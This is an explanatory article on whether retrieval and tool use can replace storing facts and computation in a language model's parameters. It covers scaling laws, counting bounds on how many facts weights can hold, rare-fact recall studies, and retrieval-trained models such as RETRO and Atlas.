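# Retrieval and Tool Use as Alternatives to Storing Capability in Model Parameters

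## Moving knowledge and computation out of a model's weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training stores what the network learns in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed when people use the model. A model can answer a question from its weights alone, or another program can help by fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, or by running a calculation and returning the result. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early systems of this kind, describes such work as "offloaded" to outside modules, and offloading is a good name for the whole practice.

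Two questions will do as examples. When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born? And what is 99 × 55?

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked a model factual questions without giving it anything to consult. They called this closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. Their model, Google's T5, had learned by filling in blanks in ordinary text, such as a sentence giving Roosevelt's birth as January 1882. After further training on questions and answers, it could give the date when asked. Larger versions did better, with scores on the quiz questions of TriviaQA rising from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Roberts and his co-authors acknowledged that T5 made up plausible answers when it had no good one, and that nobody could look up where an answer came from or correct a single fact inside the weights.

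### What a training budget buys

Two numbers describe the size of a training run: N, the count of parameters, and D, the count of tokens in the training text. Together they fix the training compute, C, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the conversion. Passing one token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then has to pass back through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run

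C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes out at about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

How good a model does that buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. In a common notation it reads

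L(N, D) = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The first term is the penalty for having too few parameters. It falls as N grows, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly. The second term is the penalty for training on too little text. It falls as D grows, and the exponent β (beta) sets how quickly. The constants A and B scale the two penalties. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable.

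Because the exponents are small, lowering the loss takes large increases in scale. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted the same formula to models' loss on the correct answers to Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. They got an α of about 0.36. At that value, doubling the parameters reduces the first term by 22%, and halving the term takes almost seven times as many parameters. Adding parameters does not change the other two terms.

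Hoffmann and colleagues found that, to make the best use of a given compute budget, developers should increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, since it is cheaper to run.

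Researchers still start from this formula and amend it where it leaves something out. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), for example, amends it to account for text repeated in training. A larger omission for retrieval and tool use is that the formula has no term for anything a system consults after training. It predicts the same loss for two systems with the same N and D, even if one of them can consult all of Wikipedia. Singh and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, R, the number of tokens in the datastore (the indexed text from which a system retrieves). Their version subtracts from the loss an amount that rises with the logarithm of R and also depends on the model's size and how long it trained.

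### Looking up a date

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave retrieval its usual abbreviation, RAG. Their system shows the steps clearly:

1. Split the text. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.
2. Embed each chunk. A small neural network turns the chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
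3. Index the vectors, so that a program can find the nearest ones without checking all 21 million.
4. Embed the question. "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" becomes a vector too.
5. Fetch the passages whose vectors match it best, typically five or ten. With luck one of them is the opening of Roosevelt's biography.
6. Place the passages in the model's input along with the question, and let the model write the answer.

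The first three steps happen once, before the first question, and the last three happen for every question. The retriever is the component that picks the passages.

Lewis and colleagues trained the answering model to work with its retriever, gave it one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. Common practice is now cruder. Singh and colleagues, for example, put five passages together in the prompt, before the question, without changing the model. This method, called in-context retrieval, works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt.

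Retrieval already had a large effect in 2020. In Lewis and colleagues' system, an answering model with 400 million parameters used retrieval to get 44.5% of Natural Questions right. Without retrieval, the 11-billion-parameter T5 got 34.5%, or 36.6% after extra training on names and dates. But the retriever had been trained on examples that matched questions from Natural Questions to passages containing the answers.

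Retrieval can also go wrong in a way that a closed-book model cannot. If step 5 retrieves the biography of Theodore Roosevelt, the model's prompt will contain a clear, well-sourced date for the wrong person. A model with retrieval also still uses knowledge stored in its weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave it 11.8% of the time, which it could only do by using what it had stored in training.

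### Handing over a multiplication

The second question requires computation, since no document needs to contain the product of 99 and 55. Even a model that has memorized the times tables still has to add 495 to 4,950 and carry digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models nearly 17,000 bare multiplications and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer, which leaves no room to write out the steps. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits and 26.5% when both had three. Its answers were off by only about 1.1% on average.

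One remedy that needs no outside help is for the model to write out the long multiplication before it answers. Each extra token requires another forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The computation that a system spends on a query after training is called test-time compute. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a thousand tokens of working take about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is tiny compared with the training run but recurs with each question. The improvement in accuracy can be large, but it isn't guaranteed. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports scores on multiplication problems, counting an answer as right only if its first 15 significant digits were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 14.2% at the minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at the maximal setting, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from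 20.6% to 42.2%.

A model that works a sum out in its own text is still closed-book. (Retrieval uses test-time compute as well, because the model has to process every fetched passage.)

The other remedy is to give the model a tool, such as a calculator. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, two guides for software developers, describe much the same loop. The developer's application sends the model a question, such as "What is 99 × 55?", and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model responds with a short structured request, known as a tool call, to use the tool `multiply` with the inputs 99 and 55. It then stops, because it cannot run the tool itself. The application does the multiplication in ordinary code and gets 5,445. It sends the original question, the tool call and the result back to the model, which either writes its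 final answer or makes another call.

The same loop works with tools other than a calculator. If the tool is a search engine, and the model can read the results and search again as often as it needs, the system is a search agent.

Tool use still depends on the weights. The model has to recognize that multiplication is needed, pick the right tool and copy the two numbers correctly. Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and reports that the models call these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. So some of the training goes into learning how to offload work to tools.

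### Why "closed-book" and not "dense"

Older papers often call the unaided model in such comparisons "dense." The word properly describes an architecture in which every parameter is used to process every token. The large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022 were all dense in this sense.

From here on, "closed-book" means any model that answers from its weights and prompt alone, whatever its architecture. Calling such models "dense" would be confusing because many current models are mixtures of experts, in which part of the network consists of many separate blocks (the experts) and a small gating component sends each token to only a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the computation needed to run it. Raschka lists more than 90 such models in *Percent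 Active Parameters per Token*. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, so it is not dense even when run without retrieval or tools. "Dense retriever" is also a standard term for a retriever that compares vectors, as in the steps above.

Mixtures of experts also make "size" ambiguous. Compute per token depends on the number of active parameters, while the total number is a better guide to how much the model could store. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones.

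### Two readings of the gain

Few people dispute that offloading can raise scores. The disagreement is over what the rise says about scaling.

On the extension reading, datastores and tools are further quantities that developers can scale, alongside parameters and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues took roughly this view in passing when they wrote that retrieval effectively increases the number of tokens a model sees in training, by a factor of about ten for RETRO, a DeepMind model with retrieval built into its training. If so, the scaling law still holds with a larger D or an extra term. Performance should improve smoothly as the datastore grows, though the gains may well shrink as models get larger, since a larger model already holds more of what the datastore contains. For any score that an aided model reaches, some larger closed-book model should reach it too, and one should be able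 to calculate how much larger that model must be.

The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute a model without retrieval or tools would need to match one that has them. At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a closed-book model that needs ten times the parameters to match the other model needs a hundred times the compute.

On the limit reading, the gains reveal things that adding parameters cannot achieve, or achieves only at absurd cost. Mialon and colleagues argued something close to this. They traced invented facts and botched arithmetic to a "fundamental defect" of language models, namely that they rely on a single set of parameters and a limited context, so that it takes massive scale to store whatever the context lacks. This reading predicts that the gain persists however large the model becomes, or even grows.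 The compute multiplier should be enormous, and for some tasks there should be no such number at all. (Both sides can quote Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation win in the long run.)

Early evidence leaned towards retrieval helping less as models grow. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported that retrieved text significantly improved the smaller models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave a family of small models passages containing the answers and found that the relative improvement fell, on average, as the models grew. Some of that decline is arithmetic, because a model that already gets 80% right cannot improve by half. The choice of measure can also reverse the trend. When Singh and colleagues tested models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieval raised the probability of the correct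 answer more for the smaller models but raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for the larger ones.

A growing gain wouldn't settle the matter either, because both readings can explain it. On the limit reading, parameters alone leave a widening gap. On the extension reading, larger models make better use of good passages, so parameters and datastores are best scaled together. Interpreting the trend also requires testing whether more parameters could have produced the same gain, and at what cost.

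The answer probably differs by task. Roosevelt's date of birth appears in many documents, and a somewhat larger closed-book model will be able to recall it. A fact that appears in only one or two documents might require a vastly larger model. The current weather in Paris, which is OpenAI's example of a task for a tool, is in no training set, so no number of parameters will supply it. Multiplication is harder to classify, because a closed-book model can improve with more training or more test-time compute, but the work grows with every digit, and a calculator gives the exact answer with very little compute.

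## How many facts the weights can hold

Facts take up space in a model's weights, and simple counting gives a minimum for the space they need. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) used this kind of count to compare answering from the weights with querying a database. They later presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 under the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

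### Counting the possible datasets

In this setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, as in (Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany). A dataset assigns one value to each pair of name and attribute.

A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible weight settings. Each setting produces one fixed set of answers, which can be correct for only one dataset.

Now count the datasets. If the attributes have V₁, V₂, … possible values, one person can have V₁ × V₂ × … different records. For n people, the number of possible datasets is that product raised to the power n. An architecture that can learn any of them needs at least one setting of the weights for each. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both counts gives

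P ≥ (n / b) × (log₂V₁ + log₂V₂ + …).

Each logarithm is the number of bits it takes to single out one value. The right-hand side grows in proportion to n, so the parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues ran their experiments on invented people with four attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
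| Current address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| One person | | 31.22 |

With 16-bit weights (b = 16), the theorem requires only about 2 parameters per person. Trained models store facts much less densely, so Houliston and colleagues suggest setting b to about 2, the number of bits per parameter that other researchers have measured. That raises the estimate to about 16 parameters per person, or 4 per fact.

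### What trained models store per parameter

The figure of 2 bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 10 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and wrote biographies in varied wording. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. They used each model's loss on the words that carried the facts to calculate how many bits it had learned. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. The depth and width of the network made little difference.

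Capacity was lower, at about 1 bit per parameter, for facts that appeared only 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains exactly 704 bits of information, and no string helps to predict another. They measured how much each trained model reduced the number of bits needed to encode the strings. As they added strings, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the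 model's size. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The two numbers measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured raw storage, counting a string as stored to the extent that the model predicts its tokens in order. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts attached to a name, and checked that a model could give them in answer to a question after some fine-tuning. They didn't count the capacity their models used to store the wording of the biographies. Their figure of 2 bits is the better guide for question answering.

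Houliston and colleagues measured how many parameters a model needs to store facts about their own invented people. They trained tiny models, with 2 layers and between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and recorded the smallest that recalled at least 95% of the facts. The number of parameters needed grew roughly linearly, starting at 5,171 and increasing by 8.14 for each fact. That is about 33 parameters per person, twice the estimate of 16, or about 1 bit per parameter. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum. The measurement might exceed the estimate because each fact was repeated too few times, since Allen-Zhu and Li also found 1 bit per parameter for facts that appeared 100 times. Alternatively, models this small may be inefficient.

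### A model that only has to ask

Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can query any database of this kind with a stack of eight blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network that processes the information at each position. The number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of people or possible values.

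They proved this by designing the network by hand. Given "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it works roughly as follows:

1. The first block works out the position of each token.
2. The second and third blocks compare the start of the question with the phrases for each attribute, and set a flag for the one that matches, here birthplace.
3. The fourth block locates the question mark and calculates the length of the name from the length of the fixed wording around it. The model can now write the start of the query, "FIND birthplace FOR".
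4. The fifth, sixth and seventh blocks keep track of how much of the query is finished and copy the name from the question, token by token.
5. The eighth block closes the query.

The database returns "Germany", and the same kind of copying puts it into the answer. Nothing in the weights concerns Thierry de Sienne.

The proof assumes that each attribute has one fixed phrasing, that questions have a maximum length, and that the database always returns the right value for a well-formed query. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

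In a toy setting, Houliston and colleagues trained the same tiny models to write a query and then use the result. Up to about 1,000 facts, these models needed more parameters as the dataset grew, just as the memorizing models did. Beyond that point, the number of parameters they needed stayed almost flat.

A test on databases that the models had never seen helps explain the change. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a baseline that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorized their training database even though they could have consulted it. Models trained on more facts learned the general procedure, which also worked on new databases.

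### Adding facts to a finished model

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six existing models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on between 500 and 50,000 of these invented facts. They trained each model either to recall the facts or to query for them, until it got at least 95% right. They checked for side effects with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage.

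The models that learned to query kept their HellaSwag scores almost intact. With 500 facts, even the worst retained at least 98% of its original score. The memorizing models' scores fell, especially for small models with many facts to learn, and even the larger ones declined beyond 10,000 facts. Learning to query took fewer than 20 training steps once the dataset was large enough, while memorizing 50,000 facts took thousands. The memorizing models' one advantage is that they answer directly, so they take less compute to run.

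Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, which is doubtful because the added facts would take up so little of the model. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts come to about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill about 195,000 parameters, or 0.14% of the smallest model. Overwriting so small a share shouldn't do much harm, even if the weights were already full. A likelier cause is long training on one narrow kind of text, which can disturb weights used for other tasks. The experiment is a good reason to use a database when adding facts to a finished model, but it is weak evidence about how many facts the weights could hold if those facts were part of the original training.

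### Rare facts in real training text

Every fact appears equally often in invented biographies, but not in real text. Early studies found that models did badly on facts that rarely appear in real text.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. (These counts are generous. In a sample that they checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.)

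Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the source text did best on the rarest ones. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves made the difference.

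"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots accuracy on rare questions against the logarithm of model size and extends the line. By that extrapolation, BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong retrieval system, over 350,000 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with PopQA, which measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved passage to read beat GPT-3 on these questions. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones.

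BLOOM was far below the counting bound, so that limit probably doesn't explain these results. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for about 350 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. A more likely explanation is that the rare facts appeared too few times in BLOOM's training data, among too much other text.

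This also weakens the extrapolation to 10¹⁸ parameters. Kandpal and colleagues' line shows only what happens when the model grows and the text stays the same, not what more repetitions or better-chosen text would do.

### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Language models already store nearly all the facts in Wikipedia in their weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text just before it on the page, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

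By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts even for the least-viewed fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth.

Recalling the facts was harder than encoding them. Without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 63.3% of its encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly. Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. But if the result holds, many errors on rare facts occur because the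 model fails to recall what its weights already contain, and test-time compute can fix some of them without a database.

Wikipedia is a fairly easy case, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts with seven tiers of questions, the hardest of which include the research fields of computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, which fits the idea that all the experts store facts.

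Newer models were not clearly better at recalling facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month after adjusting for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li calculates that scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as models' general abilities per parameter.

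On the hardest tier, the best models still scored only about 22% to 28%. These scores are low partly by design, because Li built the tiers from the successes and failures of particular models, and the hardest tier consists of questions Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer. Refusals also count as wrong answers, which makes cautious models look less knowledgeable than they are.

The two studies are consistent. Scale has brought nearly all of the sampled Wikipedia facts into the weights of the largest models, but a great deal of more obscure material lies outside Wikipedia. Gains on that material are steady, but at 20 training tokens per parameter, each 16-point gain takes a hundred times as much compute.

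### Facts and rules

The counting argument applies to facts that could have been otherwise. Thierry de Sienne might have been born in any of seven places, and which one can't be inferred from the rest of the dataset. But there is only one correct multiplication table, so the number of possible datasets is one, its logarithm is zero, and the bound is zero. This holds even for a table of all products of two numbers below 1,000, which has a million entries and would take up to 20 million bits to store as unrelated facts.

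A model that has learned to multiply doesn't need to store a multiplication table, so any limit on its arithmetic must come from computation. The same caution applies to *T1* (2025), which includes a proof that an outside tool removes the need for memorization when checking sums, because a model that can add doesn't need to memorize sums.

Most knowledge falls in between. Houliston and colleagues tested this by making relatives in their datasets more likely to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation. The more the relatives had in common, the fewer parameters the memorizing models needed. The bound still grows linearly, but only with the information that the patterns don't determine.

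However, models don't find every pattern. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test with pairs of numerical facts and the difference between them, which a model could work out by subtraction. Models that learned both the facts and the differences memorized a smaller share than models that learned each kind separately. The models that learned both seem to have stored each difference as an unrelated fact.

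The distinction is even less clear in mathematics, as Houliston and colleagues acknowledge. A theorem follows from axioms, so a model could in principle derive it each time, but the derivation may take so much test-time compute that remembering the theorem or looking it up is more efficient.

### What linear growth costs

Today's largest models have plenty of room to store facts, even though the theorem requires the number of parameters to grow linearly with the number of facts. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the four attributes above for 8 billion people would take about 125 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's total.

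Training is a bigger obstacle. To reach 2 bits per parameter, each fact has to appear about 1,000 times in the training text. If a short biography takes 40 tokens, that text comes to 320 trillion tokens, and C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times Chinchilla's training compute. Doubling the number of people doubles both the parameters and the tokens, which quadruples the compute. The same values would fit in about 31 gigabytes on a disk, not counting the names and the index.

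That comparison strongly favors the database, but it only compares how much compute each approach needs. A larger closed-book model can catch up on facts that exist when training starts and appear often enough in the text, though it needs many times more compute.

The counting argument also applies to the database, which has to hold 31 bits for every person. Someone has to collect the facts and keep them correct, and the database has to return the right entry. Houliston and colleagues assumed that it would. Kandpal and colleagues tested that step with real text. When they gave models the correct Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts. When an ordinary keyword search had to find the paragraph, retrieval still helped most on rare facts, but the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for them.

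## Models trained with retrieval built in

Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups built language models that searched ordinary text while making predictions, and some reported matching closed-book models 10 to 50 times their size. The closed-book models in those comparisons are long outdated, but these were the first serious attempts to measure how many parameters retrieval can replace. The number depended heavily on the test.

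### Forerunners

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added retrieval to a finished model without changing its weights. Their method, kNN-LM (kNN stands for "k nearest neighbors"), starts by running the model over a body of text and storing an entry for every token. Each entry pairs a vector representing the preceding text with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one. After "Dickens wrote", for instance, these might include "Dickens is the author of", followed by the title of a novel. The tokens that followed the stored contexts form a probability distribution, in which closer matches count for more, and the system mixes it with the model's own:

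p = λ × p(neighbors) + (1 − λ) × p(model).

The weight λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose by trial.

On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it retrieved only from text the model had already trained on. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In another test, a model that trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and retrieved from 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model of the same size trained on all 3 billion without retrieval.

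Some of kNN-LM's gain has little to do with retrieval. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations, without retrieval, recovers 55% of the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues found that kNN-LM helped most with names, facts and near-duplicates of sentences in the training text. Near-duplicates later became a problem for the larger models that followed.

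*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) made retrieval part of pretraining. The model learned by filling in blanks, retrieving Wikipedia passages before each guess. It also learned what to retrieve. If a passage made the right word more probable than the retrieved passages did on average, training raised that passage's score. In one sentence, about why a straightedge and compass are enough to draw an equilateral triangle, the missing word was "Fermat", as in Fermat prime. BERT, an earlier model without retrieval, gave that word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieved a passage on Fermat primes and gave the word a probability of 0.129.

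REALM, with 330 million parameters, answered 40.4% of Natural Questions correctly, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 answered 34.5%. Training REALM was awkward because the passage vectors changed as the retriever learned, so Guu and colleagues had to re-embed 13 million passages about every 500 training steps. Lewis and colleagues avoided most of that work in the original RAG system by starting with a pretrained retriever and language model and fine-tuning them together on the final task with a fixed index.

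REALM was an early retrieval-pretrained model, meaning that it received retrieved text throughout pretraining. Like kNN-LM and RAG, it was small and searched only a few billion tokens.

### How RETRO works

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, described DeepMind's RETRO, which had a datastore several hundred times larger. Two decisions made that size practical. First, RETRO stores one vector per 64-token chunk, while kNN-LM stores one per token. The researchers estimated that an index of Wikipedia takes 215 gigabytes this way, compared with 15 terabytes for kNN-LM. Second, the vectors come from a copy of BERT whose weights never change, so the index does not have to be recomputed as RETRO trains.

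The procedure is as follows:

1. Build the datastore. Each entry has a key and a value. The key is BERT's vector for a chunk of 64 tokens. The value is the chunk's text together with its continuation, the next 64 tokens of the same document.
2. Cut the text that the model is learning to predict into chunks as well. A sequence of 2,048 tokens makes 32 chunks.
3. For each chunk, find the entries with the nearest keys. These are the chunk's neighbors. RETRO uses two per chunk in training and can use more afterwards.
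4. Pass the neighbors and their continuations through a small two-layer network, the encoder, which also receives information about the chunk that prompted the search.
5. Predict the next chunk with the help of the encoded neighbors.

The last step uses chunked cross-attention. Cross-attention brings in information from another text, unlike ordinary attention, which works within one. RETRO uses cross-attention in every third layer of the main network, starting with the sixth.

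"Chunked" refers to a restriction on which positions can use which neighbors. A language model predicts from left to right, so it cannot use neighbors found by searching with tokens it has yet to predict. RETRO searches with tokens 1 to 64 and uses the results only to predict tokens 65 to 128, then searches with tokens 65 to 128 to help predict the next chunk. It predicts the first chunk without neighbors. Information from earlier neighbors can still reach later chunks through ordinary attention. Because this method preserves the order of prediction, RETRO can generate text like any other language model, and researchers can compare its loss directly with that of a closed-book model.

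The continuations need one more safeguard. If a chunk's neighbor came from the document that the model was being trained on, its continuation could contain the very tokens to be predicted. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore excluded neighbors from the same document. (Guu and colleagues had a similar rule, because otherwise their retriever would have learned to look for exact matches.)

Searching 2 trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds. That is fast enough when the model is in use, because it searches only once every 64 tokens, but too slow for training. Since BERT was frozen, Borgeaud and colleagues could find the neighbors for all the training text in advance and save them with the data. They used a datastore of 600 billion tokens for training and 1.75 trillion for testing.

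Most of the benefit comes from the continuations, the text that follows each matching chunk. In experiments on a small version of the model, Borgeaud and colleagues got 22% of the usual improvement when they supplied only the matching chunks and 56% when they supplied only the continuations. The continuation of a similar passage helps the model predict what comes next, most of all when the passage is a copy.

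### RETRO's results

The main measure was bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. On C4, a large collection of web pages, retrieval reduced it by about 15% at every size tested. RETRO with 425 million parameters scored 0.77, slightly better than a closed-book model with 7 billion (0.78).

Borgeaud and colleagues described the gain from retrieval as constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters and comparable to making the model about 10 times larger. For the two larger versions of RETRO, the factor of 10 is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained without retrieval had 7 billion parameters. All their models trained on the same 419 billion tokens, so a model with 10 times the parameters would have needed 10 times the training compute. It would have needed 100 times as much if the training text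 had also grown tenfold.

To compare RETRO with the largest models of the time, they turned to the Pile, a benchmark made up of many kinds of text. RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters, Jurassic-1, from the company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion, and DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion. In DeepMind's announcement, Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO beat Jurassic-1 on 10 of 16 subsets and Gopher on 9. The following scores, in bits per byte, show how uneven the results were:

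| Subset | Closed-book, 7B | RETRO, 7.5B | Jurassic-1, 178B | Gopher, 280B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 0.420 | 0.199 | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.645 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.803 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 0.652 | 1.163 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.626 | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.164 | 1.037 | 1.135 | 1.371 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 1.178 | 0.857 | 1.081 | 0.946 |

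The largest gains were on code and old books, which exist in many copies. Retrieval made almost no difference on the mathematics problems and the Ubuntu chat logs. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that the neighbors didn't help there, either because of what the datastore contained or because the search missed useful text. A simpler explanation for mathematics is that a similar problem with different numbers has a different answer, so a good match can still be useless.

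In their abstract, Borgeaud and colleagues claimed performance comparable to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. They left GPT-3 out of the main comparison, saying that Jurassic-1 and Gopher outperformed it on almost every subset. GPT-3's scores appear only in an appendix, copied from the report on Jurassic-1. The claim about GPT-3 therefore depends on GPT-3 being weaker than the two models that RETRO was compared with in the main results.

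GPT-3 is also a weak baseline. By the scores in that appendix, RETRO beats GPT-3 on 13 of the 16 subsets, but DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3 on 9 without any retrieval. A good part of the 25-fold reduction in parameters relative to GPT-3 must therefore come from something other than retrieval, probably the choice of training text. Comparing RETRO with DeepMind's own closed-book models can isolate the effect of retrieval, which comparisons between models from different developers can't do.

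RETRO was less impressive at answering questions. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, with 20 Wikipedia passages per question, it got 45.5% right. Without retrieval, a closed-book model of about the same size got 30.4%. But Lewis and colleagues' much smaller RAG system had already done almost as well as RETRO, and Fusion-in-Decoder, a system based on T5, had reached 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues attributed RETRO's weaker result to its relying too little on the retrieved passages.

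### Atlas and PaLM

Atlas (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a model with 11 billion parameters developed mainly at Meta, built on Fusion-in-Decoder. Given 64 example questions, it answered 42.4% of the Natural Questions benchmark correctly, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 39.6%.

The language model in Atlas is a version of T5. Its encoder reads each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, and its decoder attends to all of them at once while writing the answer. The encoder's computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages, rather than with the square of that number, as it would if the encoder read them as one long text.

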